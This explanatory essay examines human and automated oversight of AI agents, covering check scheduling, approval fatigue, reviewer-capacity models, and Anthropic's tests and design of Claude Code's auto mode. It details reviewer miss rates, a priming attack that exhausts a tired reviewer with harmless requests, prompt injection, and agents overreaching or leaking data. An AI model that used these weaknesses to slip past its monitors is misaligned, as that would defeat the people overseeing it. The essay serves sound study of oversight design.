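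For a longer job, the scheduler uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving its smaller parts once and storing the answers. It begins at the end of the job, where there is always a check, and works backward to the start. At each step, it uses the stored values of *V* to find the best next check. A ten-step job has 512 possible schedules, but this method compares only 55 pairs of *i* and *j*.

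The method also allows a different success rate for each step. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step job with four unreliable steps in the middle, the scheduler placed more checks around those four. When they varied the accuracy of all 16 steps together, it checked almost every step if accuracy was 70% or below, and only the end if it was 99%. Its schedules were only slightly faster than the best policy of placing checks at random, which used the same number of checks. Getting the number of checks roughly right therefore seems to matter more than finding the perfect positions.

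### A test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules on 48 people from a university community. They supervised a simulated agent on three tasks: filling a shopping cart (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps), and cooking in the video game *Overcooked* (16 steps). Each person did every task twice, once with scheduled checks and once with a check only at the end. The two runs of each task had different content but a mistake in the same position.

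| Task | Time saved by scheduled checks |
|---|---|
| Shopping | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 7.5% |
| *Overcooked* | 15.6% |
| All three | 13.5% |

On average, a run took 264.7 seconds with an end check and 228.9 with scheduled checks. Scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late, because the person had already stopped to approve several blocks of good work. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the scheduled checks. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker, because people had only the most recent steps to consider.

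This is good evidence that checks along the way can help when an agent has made a mistake, but weaker evidence of how much they help in ordinary use, because every run in the comparison contained exactly one planted mistake. Zhou and colleagues set their schedules for agents with success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step. At those rates, about a third of runs would contain no mistake, and the extra checks would only slow those runs down. With a more reliable agent, most runs would contain no mistake.

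The choice of error positions may have had the opposite effect. An agent's first mistake is more likely to come early, because a late first mistake requires every earlier step to be right. For the image task, the success rate of 91% implies that 46% of first mistakes would fall in the first four steps and 22% in the last four. Testing early and late mistakes about equally would therefore understate the benefit in this respect.

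The participants also had little else to do while the agent worked, and the agent's working time made up 78% of the total. Much of the benefit came from redoing less work, which shortened their wait. Someone who does other work during a run gains less from a shorter wait and loses more from each interruption. The study also compared the schedules only with a check at the end, not with a simple rule such as one check halfway, which might have given most of the benefit.

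### When the person misses the mistake

Zhou and colleagues assume in their model that a person who looks at a wrong result will recognise it and then find the step that caused it, but participants in their preliminary study failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these trials involved hotel bookings in which it was debatable whether the agent had chosen badly. In the other three, people playing *Overcooked* saw that something had gone wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself.

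Under this model, once a person approves a result, every earlier step counts as correct, and any later search for an error starts from that point. A person who misses a mistake in the approved work will therefore also look for its cause in the wrong place later.

Zhao and colleagues also worked out what happens with a checker who makes mistakes. Let ε again be the chance that a step is wrong. A checker with catch rate *r* and false alarm rate *f* accepts a wrong step with probability ε(1 − *r*) and a right one with probability (1 − ε)(1 − *f*). The share of accepted steps that are wrong is therefore

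*q* = ε(1 − *r*) / [ε(1 − *r*) + (1 − ε)(1 − *f*)]

In the earlier ten-step job, where each step is correct 95% of the time, the finished work contains a mistake 40% of the time if nobody checks it. If a person checks every step with a false alarm rate of 5%, catching 80% of mistakes lowers this to about 10%, while catching 15% lowers it only to about 37%. The job takes 329 seconds with the good checker and 317 with the poor one, who sends back less work, so a company that measured only completion time would prefer the poor checker.

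If two reviewers each catch 80% of mistakes independently and both must approve, the share of accepted steps that are wrong falls from 1.1% with one reviewer to 0.2% with two. But two people who see the same misleading request, such as "refund order 81, $80" with no mention of the single broken lamp, will probably miss the same mistake.

The other assumption is that the agent can redo the work. Redoing a search or a draft takes only time, but redoing a refund sends the money twice. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing an email to the wrong recipient and a permanently deleted file. They suggest that future versions should require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

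### Actions that nobody can undo

For an irreversible action, the builder has to compare the cost of asking with the loss that asking is likely to prevent. Asking is worthwhile when

chance of error × catch rate × loss > cost of review + cost of wrong refusals

The left side is the expected loss that the reviewer prevents. It includes the catch rate because a review prevents a loss only if it catches the mistake. The cost of wrong refusals is the share of requests that the reviewer wrongly stops, multiplied by the cost of each delay or lost customer.

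Suppose 1% of the refund agent's payments are wrong, each wrong payment loses $200, and a review costs $1 of someone's time. This example ignores wrong refusals for now. A reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × $200 = $1.60 per payment, so the review is worth its cost. The review breaks even at a catch rate of 50%, and at 15% it prevents only $0.30 per payment, so the shop would do better to skip it.

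Wrong refusals can reverse the result. If the 80% reviewer also stops 5% of correct payments and each wrong refusal costs $5 in extra correspondence, the refusals add about $0.25 per payment, and the review still saves money. At $15 each, they add $0.74, which brings the total cost to $1.74, and the review loses money.

The rule can also set the amount above which an agent should ask for approval. If 1% of payments are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of the errors and each review costs $1, the break-even loss is $125. It rises to about $667 if reviewers catch only 15%. The shop's $50 cap on unreviewed payments looks too low, since even at the 80% catch rate, reviewing a payment that could lose $50 prevents an average loss of only $0.40. The cap would make sense at that catch rate if at least 2.5% of payments near it were wrong. The loss should be measured as the amount wrongly paid, so refunding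 $80 for a broken lamp when only $40 was owed loses $40.

Multiplying the chance of a loss by its size avoids a weakness in the escalation formula from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which sets separate limits on confidence and cost. Under the expected-loss rule, a 10% chance of losing $100 and a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000 are treated the same, because both have an expected loss of $10. A fixed confidence limit would stop the first and might let the second through.

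Where the check sits changes the left side of the rule. Plan approval has a catch rate of zero for a wrong refund amount, and an end review can prevent only the part of the loss that the shop can recover.

The rule treats a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $100, though a small shop might reasonably pay far more than $100 to avoid that risk of bankruptcy. It also treats the agent's error rate as fixed. If dishonest customers discover that nobody reviews payments under $125, they will ask for $120, and the error rate just below the limit will rise. The reviewer's catch rate isn't fixed either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, so that each request for approval makes the next review less reliable. A shop with such a reviewer can't judge each request separately.

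### Horvitz and the decision to ask

The comparison between acting and asking is much older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked with Outlook email. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing.

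Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it would be for the user. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities when the user does and doesn't want the service, weighted by the probability of each. Take these illustrative values:

| Option | User wants a meeting | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

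If *p* is the probability that the user wants a meeting, acting has an expected utility of *p*, asking has 0.6 + 0.3*p*, and doing nothing has 0.8 − 0.4*p*. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below 0.29, acting is best above 0.86, and asking is best in between. These utilities depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so the threshold for acting should be higher. LookOut let users change the utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

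By the same reasoning, if a wrong refund loses $200 and asking costs $1, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 0.5%. This is the expected-loss rule with a catch rate of 100%. Horvitz could reasonably assume that rate because LookOut's users knew whether they wanted a meeting, but a refund reviewer may not know how many lamps broke. At a catch rate of 80%, the threshold rises to 0.625%, and at 15% it rises to about 3.3%.

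### Inspection stations in factories

Even earlier, manufacturers had to decide where to check their products. An item on a production line passes through several operations, and an unnoticed fault wastes all the work that follows. In the 1960s, *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, by G. F. Lindsay and A. B. Bishop, used dynamic programming to choose where and how much to inspect so as to minimize the total cost of inspection and scrap. *Optimal Test Point Selection for Sequential Manufacturing Processes* is even closer to the scheduler of Zhou and colleagues. That paper assumes perfectly reliable tests, and the cost of each test depends only on its position and that of the previous test.

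The statistician W. Edwards Deming based the decision whether to inspect at a single point on the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting a faulty one through. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes this ratio as a tipping point. The factory should inspect everything if the share of faulty items is above the ratio, and nothing if it is below. For a $1 review and a $200 loss, the tipping point is 0.5%, the same threshold that Horvitz's method gives with a perfect reviewer. Under this rule, reviewing a random tenth of the refunds would be a poor way to prevent losses, though it could still show the shop how many payments are wrong.

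Later models included inspector error. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production* found in 1982 that a constant error rate could substantially change the best number and positions of inspection stations, while random variation around that rate made little difference. This is mildly reassuring if reviewers' accuracy varies randomly from day to day, but it doesn't cover reviewers whose average accuracy falls as requests pile up.

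*Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly* (Chevalier and Wein, 1997) studies a Hewlett-Packard plant that tested every circuit board at three stages. Inspection accounted for about half of the plant's manufacturing cost, and about 55% of the components that failed the first test were actually good. Chevalier and Wein calculated the expected cost of testing, repairs and faulty boards reaching customers for each combination of stages. For all three kinds of board they examined, the cheapest plan dropped at least one stage.

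| Board | Stages to keep | Expected reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|
| First type | First and third | 20% |
| Second type | Second only | 23% |
| Third type | Second and third | 6.5% |

The tests for four components also could not tell good parts from bad, because the measurement error was larger than the real differences between parts. Similarly, a reviewer cannot tell good actions from bad when the approval prompt omits the facts they need, and asking more often doesn't fix this.

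Chevalier and Wein collected a lot of data but could not apply their full model, because the quality of the boards at one stage depended on the testing at earlier stages, and the plant had records for only one testing policy. They had to use a simpler method based on past error rates and engineers' estimates. The plant used parts of the model for about two years, until changes in its products made them obsolete. The plant's engineers believed the model had saved a significant amount of money but could not separate its effect from other factors.

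A company with an agent faces similar difficulties. Its logs record which payments a reviewer refused, but not how many wrong ones the reviewer approved. To estimate the catch rate, the company has to recheck a sample of approved payments or insert known mistakes. Rare errors are especially hard to measure. Even 1,000 consecutive correct payments are compatible with an error rate of about 0.3%, which is close to the 0.5% tipping point for a $200 loss. When the company changes the underlying model, it has to estimate the error rate again.

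## What research on alarms and warnings says about repeated approval

A company that has measured its reviewers' catch rate can't assume the rate will last, because approval fatigue may lower it. Browser makers, hospitals and airports faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and researchers have measured how people respond to their warnings. Tiredness seems to be only part of the explanation. A rested reviewer may still stop reading requests because nearly all the earlier ones were harmless.

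### Browser warnings and consent dialogs

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox, using data that users had agreed to share. Each warning filled the page and let the user leave or continue. Malware warnings appeared for sites known to spread harmful software, and phishing warnings for sites known to trick people, for example into giving up passwords. Identity (SSL) warnings appeared when the browser could not confirm that a site was genuine.

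| Warning | Users continued in Firefox | Users continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, and most people heeded them. Identity warnings often appear because an honest site is set up incorrectly, so many of the people who continued past them were probably right to do so. Akhawe and Felt could not tell which identity warnings were false.

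Part of the gap between the browsers may come from repeat visits. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning again each time. Suppose someone turns away from one suspect site and visits another nine times. This person continues past one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome. Firefox's memory was a narrow allow rule that covered one site with one particular certificate, the file that proves a site's identity. A new faulty certificate would bring the warning back. A builder could write an equally narrow rule for a coding agent, such as one that covers only a single test command.

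Chrome's figures are also consistent with fatigue. The most common identity error made up 56% of these warnings, and people continued past it 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and people continued past those 57.4% of the time. About half of the clicks on the common error came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. But Akhawe and Felt did not follow individual people as their warnings piled up, and the common error may have been harmless more often.

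Requiring an extra click did not seem to deter people. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to pass and Firefox's took one, yet more people continued in Chrome, so adding an "Are you sure?" to an approval request would probably help little. Where the browser explained the problem seems to have mattered more. Chrome named the specific identity error in the warning, and people responded differently to different errors. Firefox named it only in a second dialog, which people confirmed 78% to 88% of the time whatever the error was. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings. An agent's request to approve a refund should therefore state that the customer reported one broken lamp, because few reviewers will follow a link to find out.

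Chrome showed 16.7 million identity warnings on about 4.5 million installations in roughly five weeks, an average of fewer than four each. A refund reviewer with 60 requests a day sees far more, so fatigue could be worse. A browser user wants to reach the site and risks their own password, while a refund reviewer risks the shop's money and has less reason to hurry, unless the shop sets a target for requests answered per hour. Someone using a coding agent is closer to the browser user, since each refusal delays their own work.

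Habits can also come from other software. Böhme and Köpsell, in *Trained to accept?* (2010), showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to consent. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. Böhme and Köpsell attributed this to years of having to accept licence agreements before using a program.

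This reflex probably carries over to agents, because it depends more on how a request looks than on what it says. If a request to pay a refund looks like a request to look up an order, reviewers may answer both by reflex. But a consent dialog has no right answer, so we can't tell from the experiment how many mistakes the reflex would cause.

### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Hospital software is a closer comparison, because professionals answer its alerts at work and a mistake can injure a patient. When a doctor prescribes a drug that may react badly with another, the software shows an alert, and the doctor either changes the prescription or overrides the alert. A 2020 review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reported average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

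*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) found that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. One combination of two types of blood thinner produced half of the alerts. Some false alarms occurred because the software compared prescriptions over too long a period or did not use relevant patient data, such as heart measurements.

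Many overrides are correct, so these rates don't by themselves show negligence. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), researchers sampled 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care providers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed.

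An alert can also change what a doctor does even when the doctor overrides it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. In about 60% of these overrides, the doctor's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. This doesn't prove that the doctors did so.

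An agent's approval rate is just as ambiguous. If 2% of payments are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them and a reviewer who never reads anything approves 100%. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, recommends measuring what reviewers detect and how well they intervene, rather than checking whether an approval step exists.

Permission prompts may produce even more false alarms than drug alerts. Hospital software issues an alert when it detects a sign of trouble, while a prompt before every payment appears whether or not anything is wrong. If 2% of requests are errors, 49 of every 50 prompts are false alarms. The blood-thinner example suggests that a builder should start by finding the one or two kinds of request that cause most of the prompts and writing a better rule for them.

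### Why rare mistakes are easier to miss

A more accurate agent makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In visual search experiments, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also show this effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports it in drivers, who overlook road hazards more often when hazards become rare.

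In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out how people's judgments change when targets are rare. People could still tell targets from other objects about as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, while the change in ability was too small to distinguish from zero. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because journals preferred striking results, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

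Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, keeps ability and caution apart. Let *d′* measure how well a reviewer can tell wrong payments from correct ones, and let *c* measure how much evidence the reviewer needs before refusing. Then

catch rate = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)

false alarm rate = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With *d′* = 2.56 and *c* = 0, a reviewer catches 90% of wrong payments and stops 10% of correct ones. If *c* rises to 0.75, the same reviewer catches 70% and stops 2%.

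Among 1,000 payments of which 20 are wrong, that shift lets four more wrong payments through and delays 77 fewer correct ones, so a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should make it. But if a wrong payment costs the shop $200 and a wrong refusal costs $5, the shift costs the shop $800 and saves it $385. Telling reviewers what each kind of mistake costs might help, though these experiments didn't test that on refunds.

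The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce it, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and tell people after each answer whether it was right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

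A request for approval, like a medical scan, stays on the screen until the person decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such scans with older experiments on vigilance, in which people watched for a signal that soon disappeared. But a request may leave out information the person needs, such as the number of broken lamps in a refund request, whereas a weapon in a baggage X-ray is visible somewhere in the image.

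The effect may also be weaker for refunds than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they were right, because most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Refund reviewers seldom get such feedback.

### Watching a system that usually works

Under escalation or interval checks, a person may spend most of the time watching an agent that needs no help. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used examples from industrial plants and aircraft to explain why people do this badly. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

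Operators who only watch also lose practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and they need the most skill. They lack knowledge of the current situation as well. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Bainbridge's most serious irony is that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, then give a person the "impossible task" of checking it.

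The half-hour limit applies more to someone watching an agent's log scroll past than to someone handling permission prompts, which interrupt the reviewer and require an answer. Missing context is probably a worse problem with prompts, because a reviewer interrupted by "refund order 81, $80" has only a minute to learn what the customer wrote. Whether Bainbridge's last irony applies depends on the job. A person with the order and a photo of the lamps can judge a refund as well as the agent can, but may be unable to judge a long calculation that the agent does better.

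*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation complacency, in which people check an automated system less carefully than they should. It occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Someone who runs several agents at once is in much the same situation. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' test of scheduled checks had little else to do, so the test may overstate how well a busy person would notice mistakes.

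### The argument that agents wear down their reviewers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that current products make this worse. An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than its user can read them, while the user is also trying to get a job done. So users fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Over time they do less of the work themselves and lose the skill to judge it.

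Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they don't report a case in which it has happened. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next review harder still.

The people who build agents would have to implement some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues suggest. A program can make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's, so the agent's answer doesn't influence theirs. The refund reviewer would read the customer's message, enter $40, and only then see that the agent had proposed $80. This would catch the second lamp, but it takes longer than clicking a button. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest grouping related actions into a single review and having software do the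 checks that need no judgement.

Employers can also help by limiting the length of sessions, rotating reviewers between jobs, and having them regularly do the work without an agent. Employers should choose reviewers who don't gain from an approval, and drop targets that reward speed. They can also watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to improve the numbers being measured.

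Planted mistakes, called canaries, give more direct evidence. The shop could add one false refund request a day, with the payment disabled, and count how many the reviewer catches. After 20 working days, a reviewer who has caught 16 of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 56% to 94%, so the shop would need several months to notice a moderate decline.

It is less clear that planted mistakes make reviewers better. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. Bainbridge argued against making a system fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That problem may be smaller if reviewers know that the mistakes are planted.

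The most serious objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that people can judge a search result before using it, whereas an agent's user must follow a plan while the agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a reasonable answer about attention, but their case is weaker on lasting loss of skill. There they rely on studies of other kinds of automation, users' own reports, and a study of brain activity during essay writing, none of which measures whether months of approving an agent's actions make a person worse at it.

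Browser warnings support a related objection, that better design can solve much of the problem. Warnings appeared almost useless in early laboratory studies, and browser makers redesigned some of them in response. By 2013, most people heeded five of the six kinds that Akhawe and Felt measured. The improvement is partly only apparent, because the laboratory setting had made some people more likely to ignore warnings. In one earlier study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, since they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary, but point out that no screen design removes the fatigue of a long session.

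### A reviewer with a limited capacity

If requests themselves wear a reviewer down, sending more of them could let more harm through. Emre Turan, an independent researcher, modelled this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly after ℓ requests is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

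Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. An automated reviewer gave each action a risk score, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest, and escalated every action above a threshold to a simulated person. Lowering the threshold escalated more actions. A dangerous action could pass if the automated reviewer didn't escalate it, or if the simulated person was tired and approved it.

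| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the program escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer's capacity is 25, escalating everything lets through about 12 more of the 83 dangerous actions than escalating 64%. The extra harm comes from safe requests that arrive before a dangerous one and use up the reviewer's attention. The reviewer's reliability never falls below 20%, so an extra request at the end of the queue can only help. The best escalation rate is therefore below 100% only because the program can partly tell dangerous actions from safe ones. If it chose actions at random, escalating all of them would catch the most, even with a tired reviewer.

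Turan assumed the decline and did not fit the curve to human data, and says that the advantage of a middle rate follows directly from assuming that the reviewer tires. Separate tests have measured a decline among people approving agent commands, but they do not confirm this particular curve. The formula also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, and it does not account for recovery after a break.

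The data are also limited. Turan alone labelled the 125 actions, and when language models played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their majority view matched his labels only 74% of the time. Two-thirds of the actions count as dangerous, whereas a refund reviewer might see one wrong payment in 50. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence about any real agent. The more general point, that asking someone to approve a harmless action can do more harm than taking a minute of their time, fits the evidence from browsers and hospitals.

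An attacker could exploit the decline by sending harmless requests first. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, if the program escalates 88% of routine actions, a malicious action gets through 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. If the program escalates only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless requests. A dishonest customer could try this by sending the shop many small, valid refund requests, so the shop might limit how many one customer can make in a day.

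The formula can also be used to test the shop's $50 cap. Suppose one reviewer with a capacity of 25 handles all the day's requests, and wrong payments are spread evenly through the day. If the agent asks about all 300 refunds, the reviewer's average reliability is about 32%. If it asks only about the 60 above the cap, average reliability is 79%. The cap therefore catches more wrong payments only if those 60 refunds include at least 40% of the day's wrong payments. If most mistakes are small refunds for lamps that never broke, the shop would catch more of them by reviewing everything, even with a tired reviewer, though the review would take five hours instead of one.

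## Tests of people and automated reviewers on dangerous actions

Turan had to assume how quickly a reviewer's attention declines. In August 2026 Anthropic published a measurement in the post announcing that its coding agent, Claude Code, would use an automated reviewer called auto mode by default. To find out whether auto mode was at least as safe as an ordinary person answering permission prompts, Anthropic compared the two on the same dangerous commands.

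### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in an environment set up for the study and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

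The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers who refused 13.6% of commands at random would have refused about 16 of the 116 that auto mode allowed, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

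The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through faster. Turan also assumed a decline, but his simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas these testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. Tiredness can't explain most of those early misses. The testers had coding work to do and no particular reason to expect a dangerous command.

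Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people trust auto mode, so the result needs confirmation from someone else. The post also doesn't report what share of the harmless commands the testers refused, or what share auto mode would have blocked. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would have scored about as well as the testers. The testers were probably more discerning than that, since Claude Code's users refuse only about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work, but the experiment can't show how much more.

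The testers also had nothing real at stake. Some participants in the early studies of browser warnings continued past the warnings because they felt safe in a laboratory, and these testers may have reasoned the same way about code that wasn't theirs. But real stakes might not have made them careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey, included 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. These are self-reports, and the developers may rely on other safeguards, but the results don't support the idea that higher stakes lead people to read prompts.

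Simon Willison (2026) accepted the main conclusion that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He noted that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent evidence, especially about deliberate attacks. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which is the narrow job scope that many builders recommend.

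### People who know what to look for

People catch far more dangerous actions when they expect danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a timed browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands. Across about 409,000 decisions, the average player caught two-thirds of the threats. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands and 35% of those that went beyond the task, for example by reading stored passwords.

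About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew they were supposed to find them. Anthropic's testers saw only one threat in a whole session. Players caught 66% of threats and testers caught 13.6%, which fits the research on rare targets, although the commands were different and the players had no coding to distract them. People who review real agents are in a situation much closer to the testers'.

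Players of the game also raised false alarms. They refused 45% of the time when the agent wanted to delete old build output, a routine step before rebuilding a program, and 43% of the time when it wanted to stop a program occupying a network port. These are selected examples, and the post gives no overall false-alarm rate. But only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Others caught every threat partly by refusing nearly everything. The game was a hobby project with artificial time pressure, so the exact percentages matter less than the evidence that people both miss threats and block safe commands.

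Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people on everyday actions instead of commands. The study had 113 participants without a professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action separately, another had an automated reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules in advance for when the agent should go ahead, ask or never act.

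About 40% of the overreaching actions went through in the group that approved each action separately, 46% in the group with automated review and 60% in the group with standing rules. The six-point difference between separate approval and automated review could easily be chance, since each group had only about 40 people. Automated review had no large advantage over people here, whereas auto mode did far better than Anthropic's testers. This is probably because the actions in Yan's study were not plainly dangerous, and whether they were wrong depended on what the user had asked for.

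The standing rules did badly because participants mostly chose not to decide in advance. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to respond to prompts for most actions. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, and the other 15 ran automatically under an allow rule. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the time saved was not reliable once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules.

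### How auto mode decides

In its March 2026 account of the design, Anthropic describes a sequence of checks that becomes slower and more thorough as an action looks riskier:

1. Rules let through tool calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. They also let through edits inside the project folder, because developers can normally inspect and reverse these with version control, software that stores earlier versions of the code. The user's own allow rules still apply, except for those broad enough to let any code run.
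2. A fast filter screens everything else. It is a language model that answers only yes or no to whether it should block the call, with instructions to lean towards blocking.
3. If the filter flags a call, the model examines the same information again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
4. If the call is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and tries something else, and repeated blocks bring in the user. In an automated run with no user present, the program stops instead.

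The model applies more than twenty default rules about what to block, including deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logging and releasing software to customers. Users can adjust these rules and name the systems they trust. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that auto mode is meant never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

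The automated reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removed the results because they may contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file to redirect the agent. Before the agent reads the results, a separate program scans them for such instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. The reviewer also did worse on Anthropic's tests when it was given the explanations and results. But without the results, if an agent asks to cancel job 123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

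Anthropic tested the fast filter alone and then both stages together, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded its authority, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out.

| | False alarms on real calls | Misses on real overreaching actions | Misses on artificial data leaks |
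|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage examines only the calls that the filter has flagged, so it can release a call but never add a block. This reduces false alarms but can let more dangerous calls through. If 10 of every 10,000 calls are dangerous, then at these rates the slower stage prevents about 810 needless interruptions and lets through one more dangerous call. That looks like a good trade for a developer who can recover from most mistakes, but a bad one if the extra call deletes a company's customer records.

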